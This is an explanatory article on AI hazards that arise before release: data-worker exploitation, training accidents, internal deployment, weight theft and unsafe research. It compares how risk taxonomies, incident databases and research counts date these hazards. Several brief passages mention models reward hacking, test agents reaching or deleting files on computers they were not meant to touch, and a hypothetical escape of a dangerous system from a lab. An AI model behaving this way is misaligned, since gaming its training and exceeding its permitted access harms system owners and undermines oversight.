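# AI Hazards Before Release: Development and Supply-Chain Risks That Risk Taxonomies Underlist

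## What "before deployment" means, and which hazards arise there

Pre-deployment hazards of artificial intelligence (AI) are sources of possible damage that arise while a developer is planning, building or testing a system, before people outside the company use it. Examples include the mistreatment of workers who label training data and a poorly guarded server that holds an unreleased model. Most published lists of AI risks concentrate on problems that arise after release, such as fraud, misinformation or unfair decisions. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the largest review of such lists, classed 62% of the risks it coded as arising after deployment and only 13% as arising before it; the rest spanned both periods or had no clear timing.

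Those figures are hard to interpret because writers on AI disagree about when deployment begins. A phrase like "the risk arises" can also refer to when somebody creates a danger, when something goes wrong, or when somebody gets hurt.

### Hazard, harm, risk and taxonomy

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a harm is damage done. For example, a frayed cable is a hazard because it could cause a harm such as an electric shock. The risk depends on how likely the shock is and how bad it would be. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) takes these meanings of hazard and risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards.

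For AI, they then narrow "hazard" to the underlying causes that stop a system from doing its intended job. That definition suits engineers who want a pedestrian detector or a power-grid model to work properly, but it leaves out sources of harm that don't affect performance. A model can work perfectly even though the people who labelled its data earned too little to live on, and a stolen copy of a model works as well as the original. The broader meaning in Guide 51 covers both cases.

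A risk taxonomy sorts risks into categories. Slattery and colleagues found that some authors sort by cause (how, when or why something goes wrong) and others by effect (who suffers what), and that the two approaches do not merge well. So they built one taxonomy of each kind and used both to classify 1,725 entries from 74 documents. Their causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Their domain taxonomy has seven areas, including privacy, misinformation and socioeconomic harm.

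Their definition of an AI risk, which follows the Society for Risk Analysis, covers unfortunate occurrences from either the development or the deployment of AI, so damage during development is in scope. They did not record likelihood or severity, so an entry about a nuisance counts as much as one about a catastrophe.

### Six stages in the life of a language model

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, divides work on an AI system into six stages in its framework for classifying AI systems (OECD, 2022). The stages are planning and designing the system, gathering and preparing the data, building the model, checking that it works (verification and validation), deploying the system, and operating and monitoring it. Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Repository use the same six stages to sort governance documents.

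A hypothetical company decides in early 2024 to build a language model. This is a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next word, and can then answer questions, summarise documents or write code. At the planning stage, the company chooses the model's purpose, how much computing power to buy and which tests the model must pass.

Engineers then gather data by copying text from the web and buying records from other firms. Contractors hire data workers, who are paid to label, write, rate or filter material. The OECD counts all of this as one stage, along with cleaning the data, checking it for gaps and documenting what it contains.

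In the building stage, the company trains the model by adjusting billions of numbers, called the model weights, to improve its predictions. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and an algorithm adjusts the weights according to a score. In some of this training, the model works as an agent, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line.

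Verification and validation test whether the model does what its designers intended and whether it can do anything dangerous. The OECD assigns this stage to developers and modellers, the same group that builds the model. System integrators handle deployment by connecting the model to products. Operators then monitor its behaviour and eventually decide to retire it. The current text of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), last revised in 2024, lists retirement as a seventh phase.

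In real projects, the stages often repeat. If testers find that a model gives bad advice about medicines, the company may collect more data, and a model already on sale may be trained further. The OECD notes that the stages need not come in sequence, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that "before" and "after" simplify a cycle of release, monitoring and retraining. The cycle can also be divided differently. Schnitzer and colleagues use five stages and combine evaluation with deployment, so a hazard they assign to that stage could arise before or after release.

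The OECD also has a coarser division, between AI "in the lab" (conception and development, before deployment) and AI "in the field" (use and change afterwards). It applies the parts of its framework on data, models and tasks to both, but applies the part on people and planet, which covers whom a system affects and what it does to their rights, only in the field. This makes sense for a tool whose main purpose is to describe systems in use, and the OECD does mention people who label data as participants in the lifecycle. Still, someone who filled in the framework for a model in the lab would have little prompting to ask whether anyone had been harmed there. The OECD takes a wider view in its policy work. *Advancing accountability in AI* calls for risk management at every stage, starting with planning.

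### Five hazards and where they arise

The exploitation of data workers arises mainly at the data stage. It covers low or withheld pay, insecure contracts and exposure to disturbing material without proper support. It can recur later, because companies also pay people to rate a model's answers during training and to provoke bad answers during testing.

Accidents during training and testing are unintended events that harm the model, the developer or outsiders. They can happen only once the model has some capabilities. For example, a model trained with a flawed scoring rule might learn to cheat, or an agent being tested might reach a computer that its testers did not intend it to access.

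Once a model works, its developer can use it inside the company, for example to write code or run experiments for the next model. This internal deployment usually begins between the building stage and external release, though the company may never release the model. It is hazardous because a model with unknown faults gets access to valuable systems while nobody outside the company can see what it does there.

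An intruder can steal model weights as soon as training produces any worth stealing, and the risk lasts for as long as the developer keeps them secret. The intruder can attack the developer directly or go through the AI supply chain (the people, data, software, hardware and contractors that the developer depends on).

Unsafe research practices are the least tied to any one stage. They include work done without the review, containment or consent that its dangers call for, as well as a company cutting its tests short or ignoring staff who object. The category overlaps somewhat with accidents, since an accident is one possible result of an unsafe practice.

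### When deployment begins

The imagined company finishes training its model in January 2025. Its own programmers start writing code with the model in February, a thief copies the weights in May, and the company opens the model to customers, including a bank, in September. The theft came before deployment if deployment means release to customers, but not if it includes internal use.

Under the definition in *The AI Risk Repository*, the programmers' use of the model in February came before deployment. Slattery and colleagues adapted their timing categories from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He had not defined deployment, so they took it to mean use of a product "by end users rather than just by developers". The programmers work for the developer, so the model was not deployed until September. The definition is slightly unclear about some other employees, such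 as an accountant at the company who drafts letters with the model and is neither a developer in the ordinary sense nor a customer. But the natural reading puts a company's own use of an unreleased model before deployment.

The International AI Safety Report of 2025, written by 96 experts, uses "deployment" differently, counting use by the system's own developer as one form and release to the public or to private customers as another. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) builds on that passage and defines internal deployment as making a system available for access or use only within the organisation that develops it. It also found that most of the American and European legal texts it reviewed could be read as using "deploy" to cover more than public release. In this sense, the company deployed its model in February, so the theft three months later happened after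 deployment.

Engineers often use "deployment" in a different sense. In its guide to the AI lifecycle, the GSA, the US federal government's purchasing and property agency, uses "deploy" for the move into production, where a model processes live data from outside its training. This definition depends on the data rather than on who uses the model, so programmers running the model on the company's real code in February would probably count as deployment too. The wording in the OECD's current lifecycle, "make available for use/deploy", does not settle which sense applies because it does not specify the users.

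The European Union's AI Act uses a separate pair of terms, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines. "Placing on the market" means first making a system or a general-purpose model available on the Union market. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose", so a provider can put a system into service without having any customers. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces the definition of a deployer as any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal and non-professional use. That wording does not exempt the firm that built the system. The February coding is less certain, because "putting into service" applies to systems and not to bare models, and because it is open to interpretation whether writing the company's own code was the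 intended purpose.

The meaning of "before deployment" in *The AI Risk Repository* covers a longer period than any of the others. If Slattery and colleagues had counted internal use as deployment and changed nothing else in their coding, the 13% would have stayed the same or shrunk. Calling the February step "internal deployment" and the September step "external release" avoids the ambiguity.

### Three dates for one risk

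Even when the meaning of deployment is agreed, a taxonomy can date the same risk in different ways. Suppose some of the records the company bought in 2024 were old loan decisions from a lender whose staff had refused people from certain districts more often than their repayment history justified. The model learned the pattern. In March 2026 the bank uses the model to help assess applications, and the model recommends refusing a woman from one of those districts who would have repaid. A bank employee follows the recommendation. In April the applicant loses the flat she had hoped to buy.

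The company created the hazard in 2024, the event took place in March 2026, and the worst of the harm occurred in April. The woman never used the model, which is normal for this sort of system. In the OECD's example of credit scoring, the users are bank employees and the people affected are consumers.

Schnitzer and colleagues date risks by the first of these moments. They assign bias in training data to the stage at which developers collect and prepare the data, even though its effects show up much later. Their example is a self-driving car that may recognise some pedestrians less reliably than others, and they cite evidence that standard detection models detect light-skinned people better than dark-skinned people. Biased data could cause this, but so could a poor choice, at the modelling stage, of the formula that scores errors in training. One harm can therefore result from several hazards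 that arise at different stages. Schnitzer and colleagues look this far back because they want developers to catch each hazard as early as possible.

Slattery and colleagues record only one time for each risk, the stage at which the original document presents it as occurring. Their example of a pre-deployment risk is a vulnerability that coding errors leave in a model, and their example of a post-deployment risk is misuse. The first is dated by when the flaw is created, the second by when the misuse happens. A document that lists "biased data collection" would therefore probably be classified as pre-deployment and one that lists "unfair refusal of credit" as post-deployment, although both might concern the same applicant. If a document describes both the flaw and the harm that follows from it, the entry goes under "Other".

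The dates can be further apart for some of the five hazards than for others. The table gives a hypothetical example of each hazard and includes the loan records for comparison.

| Hazard | Somebody creates the hazard | The event | The harm lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased loan records | The company buys the records | The bank refuses an applicant | On the applicant, after release |
| Exploitation of data workers | A contractor sets the pay and the tasks | A worker spends weeks reading violent text | On the worker, before release, and perhaps for years |
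| Accident in training or testing | Engineers leave a gap in a test environment | An agent deletes files on an outside computer | On the owner of the files, before release |
| Internal use of an unreleased model | Managers give the model access to company code | The model inserts a faulty line | On the company at once, or on customers once the code ships |
| Theft of model weights | The company stores the weights on a weak server | A thief copies them | On the thief's later targets, before or after release |
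| Unsafe research practices | A team skips a review | An experiment upsets people who never agreed to take part | On those people, before release |

Whether some of these rows count as pre-deployment depends on whether a taxonomy uses the date of the hazard, the event or the harm. A taxonomy that uses the date of harm may list a theft in May 2025 as a post-deployment risk, because the thief first uses the model for fraud in 2026. But the case of the worker who reads violent text in 2024 belongs before deployment whichever date a taxonomy uses, because the hazard, the event and the beginning of the harm all come before the company has a product to release.

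## Counts of risks, incidents, policy documents and research papers

Four large counts show how attention to AI is divided between the periods before and after deployment. Deployment and use get more attention in lists of risks, reported incidents and government documents, while the earlier stages get more in research papers from the leading AI companies.

### Building the AI Risk Repository

The 62% and 13% figures come from a systematic review, a study in which researchers set their search terms and inclusion rules in advance. Slattery and colleagues registered their plan in April 2024. On 4 April they searched Scopus, an index of academic publications, and seven servers that host papers before peer review. They looked for works in English whose title, abstract or keywords included a term for AI, a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard".

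They wanted lists that classify the risks of AI in general, so they left out works confined to one place, industry or product, works about a single category of risk, and works that only repeated someone else's list.

Two researchers screened the results with software that learned from their decisions and moved records likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. Before starting, they compared their decisions on 23 records and agreed on 21. One of their conditions for stopping was a run of 50 irrelevant records. When they reached it, one of four papers they already knew to be relevant was still several thousand places down the queue, which they attributed to a bug. They switched to a second model, found that paper almost at once, and continued until they had again seen 50 irrelevant records in a row. They then checked the references of the papers they had kept, looked for later works that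 cited them, and asked experts what was missing.

The first version of the repository, in 2024, held 777 risks from 43 documents. Experts and readers proposed 44 more documents by March 2025, and the team accepted 22. They proposed another 78 by December 2025, and the team accepted 9. This brought the total to 74 documents, 93% of which appeared after 2020.

Five members of the team copied the risks into a database, keeping each document's own wording and headings. Three of them then classified the entries, with one person judging each entry and consulting the group when that seemed useful. They coded 1,480 of the 1,725 entries by cause and timing, so 245 entries have no timing code.

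### The split by timing

Of the 1,480 coded entries, 13% (about 190) concern the time before deployment, 62% (about 920) concern the time after it, and 25% (about 370) are labeled "Other". For example, generative models' use of electricity, cooling water and rare metals is labeled "Other" because developers need these resources both to train a model and to run it.

More entries fall after deployment than before it however the unclear cases are counted, but the size of the gap depends on how they are handled. The "Other" group is larger than the pre-deployment group. Without it, 17% of the dated entries fall before deployment (13 of 75 percentage points). If every "Other" entry belonged before deployment, the share would be 38%, though that is an extreme assumption, since many of these entries concern both periods. Even if all 245 uncoded entries were also counted as pre-deployment, 53% of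 the full 1,725 would still fall after deployment.

Slattery and colleagues also group risks by both timing and cause. They call a risk "intentional" if the outcome was an expected result of someone pursuing a goal, even if nobody wanted the damage for its own sake. The table shows each combination as a share of all coded risks, but they do not give exact figures for shares below 2%.

| Cause and intent | Before deployment | After deployment |
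|---|---|---|
| Human, intentional | 2% | 18% |
| Human, unintentional | 3% | 4% |
| Human, intent unclear | under 2% | 3% |
| AI system, intentional | under 2% | 5% |
| AI system, unintentional | 2% | 14% |
| AI system, intent unclear | under 2% | 9% |
| Other cause, intentional | under 2% | 2% |
| Other cause, unintentional | under 2% | 2% |
| Other cause, intent unclear | under 2% | 4% |

The imbalance varies widely across the rows. The two periods have almost equal counts for the unintended results of human decisions, such as a poor choice of training data. Most of the gap comes from people who misuse AI on purpose and from AI systems that misbehave once in use.

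Stealing model weights is intentional, and a coder would probably also class very low pay for data work as intentional, because the contractor who sets it can expect the workers to suffer. When a document places such risks before deployment, they belong in the top left cell, which holds 2% of the entries, or roughly 30 across 74 documents. That cell must also include every other deliberate act during development, such as designing an AI system to do harm. There can't be many entries on weight theft and data labour combined, then, unless many of them are coded as "Other".

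### How many documents mention any early risk

Pre-deployment risks look less underlisted when counted by document than by entry. Slattery and colleagues write that 46 of the 74 documents (59%) contain at least one pre-deployment risk, but 46 out of 74 is 62%. About 44 documents have a mark in the pre-deployment column of their table, which does come to 59%, so the percentage is probably right and the figure of 46 is probably a slip. Two other documents have blank rows because they contain no risks that fit the scheme.

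Either way, about three in five documents include at least one risk that arises before deployment, while more than nine in ten include at least one that arises after it. Most people who write lists of AI risks have evidently thought about the development period, but they list few risks from it.

The share of risks placed before deployment has risen by three percentage points since the 2024 version, in which 10% fell before deployment, 65% after and 24% under "Other". The share attributed to human decisions has also risen, from 34% to 38%, while the share attributed to AI systems has fallen from 51% to 42%. The first 43 rows of the document table seem to be the original 43 documents. About half of those have a pre-deployment mark, compared with 22 of the 31 added later (71%).

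This may reflect growing interest in development among writers on AI risk, or it may reflect a change in how documents reach the repository. The original 43 came largely from a systematic search and the later 31 from recommendations, and the documents people recommend may differ from those a search finds. Either explanation would produce the same numbers.

### Limits of the repository's figures

One person chose the timing label for most entries. The agreement on 21 of 23 records concerned which papers to look at, so it doesn't show whether two people would date the same risk in the same way. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that duplicate coding would have left less room for error, and that nobody outside the team has tested whether independent users can apply the categories reliably. The timing category needs such a test more than most because a case like the biased loan records could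 take either label.

About a quarter of all coded entries would have to move from "after" to "before" to remove the imbalance between the two periods. Ordinary disagreement between coders is unlikely to account for that, because the errors would have to be nearly all in one direction. A shared habit of dating every risk by its final harm could come closer to shifting that many entries.

The entries are also not independent, and they vary in breadth. Three of the 74 documents are taxonomies by Laura Weidinger, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and various colleagues, published in 2021, 2022 and 2023. The first two include no pre-deployment risks. If three related papers list the same risk, it enters the database three times. Because the team followed each document's own headings, a document that divides fraud into six kinds adds six entries, while one that lists "insecure development practices"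 adds one. The 62% is a share of headings, unweighted by severity or likelihood, and is a poor measure of how many distinct things can go wrong.

The rule excluding works on a single category of risk may affect the five hazards most. Slattery and colleagues added it after registering their plan, to keep only the most relevant documents. It makes sense for a review of general taxonomies, but it removes specialist work by design. Their bibliography cites a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, on the theft of model weights, but the report is not among the 74 documents. The rule would also exclude a study wholly about the treatment of data workers.

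The rule also excludes specialist work on problems that arise after release. The team's example of an excluded work is one solely about types of unfair decision-making, which is mostly a problem of systems in use. The rule therefore does not obviously bias the count. It would do so only if weight theft and data labour tend to be covered in specialist works, while fraud and misinformation also appear in general lists. That seems likely, but it can't be checked from the review.

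Slattery and colleagues write that the appropriate split would depend on evidence about how often risks occur and how severe they are, which their review did not gather, so they don't claim that the current split is wrong. They warn that too much attention to the later period could hide threats from development itself. They also suggest that future research might look at human-caused risks before deployment, which they say receive minimal attention. "Minimal" fits the number of entries in their table, but it fits the number of documents less well, because most documents mention something from the early period.

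### Incidents that have already happened

The AI Incident Database, a collaborative online archive, records events, whereas lists of risks record what their writers expect or fear. Its maintainers use the same causal taxonomy, with the same wording for the timing categories. On 22 July 2026, the database showed 958 incidents (97%) after deployment, 22 (2%) before deployment and 8 (just under 1%) under "Other".

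The share of unclear cases is much smaller than the 25% in the repository. Some difference is to be expected, because an event has a date, which a general description of a risk often lacks. A heading like "privacy violations" could refer to collecting training data or to a chatbot revealing someone's address, but a news story about a leaked address is much less ambiguous.

Most of the coded incidents affected users or the public. Failures of capability or reliability account for 253, fraud and targeted manipulation for 193, unfair discrimination for 115, and false or misleading information for 105. Together these four categories make up about two-thirds of the 988 incidents. The five largest risk domains cover 948. If each incident has only one domain, at most 40 belong to the other two (human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harm). A case about the working conditions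 of data workers would most naturally go in the socioeconomic domain.

People submit incident reports through the database's website, and the reports enter a queue for editors, who have a guide for handling them. An event therefore reaches the database only if someone outside learns of it, considers it an AI incident and reports it. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, a study of what AI researchers publish, call such databases piecemeal and note that outside scholars usually study incidents only after the press has reported them.

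The database's page for this taxonomy names Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor as maintainers and defines the categories, but does not explain who assigned each incident to a category or whether a second person checked the assignments. The share of the database that the 988 incidents represent is also unclear. In their 2024 version, Slattery and colleagues wrote that the database contained over 3,000 cases in which AI systems had caused or nearly caused harm. Either the larger figure counts several reports of one incident separately, or the coding covers only part of the database.

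Because the collection covers cases where an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, it can be expected to include few incidents from before release. If a contractor withholds pay from someone who labels images, the contractor causes the harm, and the AI system may not exist yet. If a thief copies a model's weights from a server, the model is what was stolen, not what caused the harm. A strict editor could reject both cases, however serious. Accidents during training and testing fit the description much better, as do faults caused by a company's internal use of a model.

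The count excludes testing accidents that developers disclosed after 22 July 2026, and it may also miss some that became public shortly before, because they were still in the queue or had not yet been coded. With only 22 pre-deployment incidents, a handful of additions would noticeably change that number but barely affect the overall split. If editors added another 22 and nothing else, the pre-deployment share would rise from 2% to a little over 4%.

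Among dated entries, 17% of the risks in the repository fall before deployment, compared with 2% of the incidents. This difference may arise because early incidents are less visible, rather than because the published lists exaggerate early hazards. A failure in a product with millions of users has many witnesses, while an accident on a company's internal server may have none outside the company. The 22 early incidents are therefore a minimum count, and the actual total is unknown.

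### Government documents, sorted by lifecycle stage

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind the repository, has also used a language model to classify more than 1,000 laws, regulations, standards and similar documents. The documents come from AGORA, an archive kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The current results use a snapshot from 23 March 2026. The classification covers risks, industries, the parties a document addresses and the six OECD lifecycle stages.

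The project began with a pilot. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) classified over 950 documents. To choose a method, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best, and the team then ran it on the whole archive.

The model scores each document on each category from 1 to 3. The scale appears in a related study, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). For risks, a score of 1 means the document does not mention the risk, a 2 means it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and a 3 requires clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. The document has to address the risk itself. For example, a law that sets up an oversight board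 does not count as covering "governance failure" unless it describes how such a board might fail.

The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that documents mention risks most often in connection with deployment and with operation and monitoring, and less often with data collection and processing. It calls this a "post-hoc framing" of risk and recommends more attention to the data stage, so that requirements apply earlier. It also finds that five risks appear at all six lifecycle stages: security vulnerabilities, lack of robustness, governance failure, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. Societal risks and risks specific to the most advanced models appear at fewer stages.

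The summary gives this ranking without percentages, so it cannot be compared numerically with the 13% and 62%. It also compares the two latest stages with only one early stage, data, and does not give the ranks of planning, model building and verification. A law that requires tests before a product goes on sale belongs partly to verification, which comes before deployment. If many documents contain such rules, the documents as a whole could focus less on the late stages than the comparison with data suggests.

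Six documents are enough to choose between models for the coding, but far too few to estimate how often the chosen model gets a stage wrong. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that a systematic validation is still under way and that readers should treat the patterns as indicative until it is finished. Meanwhile, the team uses spot checks to find mistakes.

*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a newsletter by learnbydoingwithsteven, summarizes the project's April 2026 report, but this account is second-hand and deserves caution. According to the summary, most documents touch on several stages, and the model has trouble distinguishing deployment from operation and tends to assign both too widely. Confusing the two would not affect the present question, because both are late stages. But if the model assigns late stages to documents that barely address them, some of the lean towards deployment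 is measurement error.

Most of the documents come from the United States. Hung and colleagues used the 684 federal ones that were last active between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. These include bills that never passed as well as laws in force, so the counts measure what officials and legislators write about AI, not what companies must obey. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the federal documents that mention it cover it in enough detail to score a 3.

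The archive's scope is a bigger problem for hazards before release. AGORA includes documents that directly and substantively address AI, and usually excludes general laws that also apply to it. But wage law covers data workers as it does other employees, and laws against computer intrusion and trade-secret theft cover stolen model weights. A country could thoroughly protect both data workers and model weights without any document that AGORA would include. Hung and colleagues likewise caution that low coverage in their results does not show that a risk lacks adequate regulation.

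The results by type of risk suggest that AI-specific documents cover some of these hazards more than others. System security is among the most frequently addressed risks, and the repository's definition of it includes software development tools and hardware, so some of this coverage probably concerns protecting models before release. Most socioeconomic risks, which would include harm to workers, get much less coverage.

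Hung and colleagues also use a survey from late 2025 in which 272 experts judged how severe and how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds and saw the group's answers between rounds. The survey does not show whether risks are more severe before release or after it, because it uses the repository's categories, and most of them cover both periods. For instance, "System security vulnerabilities and attacks" includes weaknesses that arise in development and attacks on finished products, and the experts rated the category as a whole.

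### Research papers lean the other way

Strauss and colleagues examined published AI research and were concerned about the opposite gap. They argue that companies devote a growing share of their safety research to models in the laboratory and neglect what happens once people use them.

One study collected papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 with at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research, and from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies, and sort them into eight categories.

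The reported total of 9,439 papers seems to include a double count. It is the sum of two rows in a table, one for safety and reliability papers and one for "all" generative AI papers. If "all" includes the safety and reliability papers, the true total is 8,261 and their share of the sample is 14% instead of 12%, which is not an important difference.

Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divide the credit for each paper in proportion to its authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI is credited with half the paper and half its citations. By this count, the companies produced 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities 3,578, but the company papers received more citations (119,845 against 78,858).

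Among safety papers, the companies' influence is greatest in alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) and in testing and evaluation. Strauss and colleagues treat both as mainly pre-deployment work. They used two language models to classify the testing papers. Only about 15% to 35% were found to deal substantively with systems in use, for example through user studies or live monitoring, though the models left many papers unclassified. Research on ethics and bias comes mostly from the universities.

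The study measured research on the period after release by searching titles and abstracts for keywords on medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and a few other subjects where deployed AI could do serious harm. The search found 67 papers from the companies, or 4% of their output, and 217 from the universities, or 6%. Only 9 of the company papers concerned medicine and 8 concerned misinformation, compared with 53 on each subject from the universities.

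These percentages are shares of all research on generative AI, so the other 96% of company papers can't be counted as research on safety before deployment. Only about 16% of the companies' papers are on safety or reliability, and most of the rest are about making models work better. The keywords are also imprecise, since only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical papers they matched counted as safety research. A paper that presents a new model for financial text would presumably count as research on a "high-risk" area even if it never discussed a risk.

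The sample also has gaps. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, which companies release with a model to describe it and its safety tests, and did not collect papers from Meta's own website. At least one very widely cited OpenAI paper seems to be missing. The sample ends in March 2025, so it doesn't cover any later changes in what companies study. The exact proportions are therefore uncertain, but these gaps don't make it likely that the sample missed a large amount of published research on deployed systems.

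### How both findings can hold

The two results don't contradict each other, because they use "pre-deployment" in different senses. Slattery and colleagues classify a risk by when a document presents it as occurring, while Strauss and colleagues classify a paper by whether it studies a model in the laboratory or a system in use.

Suppose a company tests an unreleased model to see whether it would help a criminal write malicious software. The repository classes the crime as a post-deployment risk because it would take place after release, but a paper about the test is pre-deployment research because the test takes place before release. The same is true of much alignment work, in which developers train a model before release so that it won't insult or mislead its users afterwards. If most lists of risks concern what users and criminals do with a finished product, and companies try to deal with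 those problems before they sell it, one would expect both patterns.

The two studies can even place the same phenomenon at different stages. Reward hacking occurs when a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task its developers intended. Slattery and colleagues mention it among the faults that people may introduce during design and development. Strauss and colleagues include it in their keywords for behavioural risks in deployed systems, alongside persuasion and addictive features. Both choices are defensible, since the fault begins in training and can cause harm in use. But a paper on reward hacking could then count as evidence that deployment is neglected in one study's terms, or that development receives attention in the other's, depending on whether the coder was thinking of training or use.

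The research count therefore does not show that the five hazards already get plenty of attention. The papers on alignment and testing are nearly all about how a model behaves. Some of that work bears directly on training accidents and the dangers of using an unreleased model inside the company, because a developer who understands a model's faults is better able to contain them. It is much less useful for protecting workers who label violent text or preventing the theft of model weights. Strauss and colleagues did not count papers on either subject separately.

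## How individual taxonomies treat the five hazards

Of eight taxonomies published from 2015 to 2026, only one has a heading for the treatment of data workers, and none has one for stolen model weights or for a developer's own use of an unreleased model. Many of the hazards without their own heading would fit under a broader one, such as security or employment, but a reader not looking for them could easily miss them.

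### Lists by outcome and lists by stage

Outcome-based lists group risks by what goes wrong, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, while stage-based lists group or tag them by when in a system's life things go wrong. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), who work for Eticas, a firm that sells audits of AI systems, compared 18 frameworks in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* and found two other arrangements, by the source of the risk and by ethical principle. They classify their own list and the AI Risk Repository as outcome-based and IBM's AI Risk Atlas as stage-based, although two of the Atlas's five groups, "non-technical" and "agentic", are not stages.

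*Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, sorts risks into proper use, misuse and attacks. Since its January 2025 edition, the guide has also ordered the risks within each group by when they arise in a model's life.

The list by Schnitzer and colleagues suggests that organizing hazards by stage does not necessarily capture more of the five. They tag 24 hazards with the stages at which each can arise. Of these, 21 belong at least partly to scoping, data or modelling, and 16 belong only to those stages. Yet the list has no entry for data workers' conditions or model theft, because Schnitzer and colleagues count only causes that stop a system from working as intended. The list is also a first version, which they developed around one industrial project for detecting power-grid faults and plan to extend.

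The meaning of a stage label also varies between lists. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015), from which the AI Risk Repository took its timing categories, classifies systems by how and when they became dangerous. It uses two periods, before and after deployment, and four kinds of cause: human intent, human error, the environment, and the system's changes to itself. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020) keeps both periods but only the first two causes, and gives real cases for each of the four combinations.

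Aliman and colleagues date a risk by when the danger forms, so they file deepfake pornography, disinformation and voice-cloning fraud before deployment. In one of their cases, a fraudster cloned the voice of a company's chief executive and obtained about $243,000. The AI Risk Repository would file the same fraud after deployment, because misuse is its standard example of a post-deployment risk, even though both schemes derive from the same grid and use the same words. A pre-deployment column with many entries may therefore contain mostly harms to the public from finished tools.

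Conversely, Yampolskiy classifies as post-deployment a hypothetical case in which hackers or activists help a dangerous system escape from a laboratory, even though its makers were only testing it and never intended to deploy it. He acknowledges that the boundary between pre- and post-deployment is not clear-cut in reality and becomes "very blurry" for self-improving systems.

Eticas groups risks by outcome and tags each of its 70 subcategories with one or more stages: pre-processing (collecting and preparing data), in-processing (training and tuning) and post-processing (deployment and monitoring). A tag marks where a risk surfaces or where an auditor can best assess it. The subcategory for worse outcomes among protected groups has only the post-processing tag, although Galdon Clavell and colleagues give unrepresentative training data as an example of a cause. Schnitzer and colleagues place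 biased data at the data stage, so someone who filtered both lists for early risks would find the problem only in Schnitzer's.

### Data workers

*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) treats data labour most fully. "Data and content moderation labor" is one of its seven categories for what people can evaluate in a generative system before it has a particular application. The category covers crowdworkers, who complete large numbers of small tasks, often through an outside company, at every stage from labelling data to moderating a released model's output.

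With a separate category, Solaiman and colleagues can detail what to check. They recommend comparing working conditions with published standards for fair crowdwork, and recording who the workers were, what instructions they received and how they were paid. For workers who view child sexual abuse material or graphic violence, they suggest documenting whether the employer offers immediate trauma support, long-term psychological care and regular breaks, and whether it limits how much of this material workers see in a session.

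*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) mentions the same hazard but leaves it out of its taxonomy, which sorts 21 risks into six areas, such as misinformation and malicious uses. The report covers the risks of *operating* language models, not those of training them, so the AI Risk Repository records no pre-deployment risk for it. In a passage on its limitations, the report gives the working conditions of data annotators or "ghost workers" as its first example of an excluded concern.

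The blank in the Repository's pre-deployment column therefore reflects a decision about scope, not ignorance of the problem, but a count of entries would be the same either way. Someone who saw only the six headings could also be misled, because the introduction describes the taxonomy as covering the "development and use" of language models. *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), a conference paper by much the same team, again sorts 21 risks into six areas and has the same blank in the Repository.

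The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines the 24 subdomains of the Repository's outcome taxonomy, one of which can cover data labour without naming it. Suppose a contractor pays a woman very little to read violent text for an unreleased model, and she can't afford to leave. The nearest subdomain is "Increased inequality and decline in employment quality", and its definition mentions "exploitative dependencies between workers and their employers", which describes her situation well.

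However, the same definition attributes these harms to the "widespread use of AI", and nobody is using this model yet, so on a strict reading her case falls outside it. A coder would probably put her case in this subdomain anyway, because no other fits better. It would then be grouped with the case of a translator who loses work to a chatbot, and the subdomain's total would not show how many entries concerned each kind of worker. A patient reader could still separate the two using the full database, which keeps quotations and page numbers from the original documents.

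Other lists include problems with the work but leave out the workers. Schnitzer and colleagues, for example, list "incorrect data labels" but not the treatment of the people who write them.

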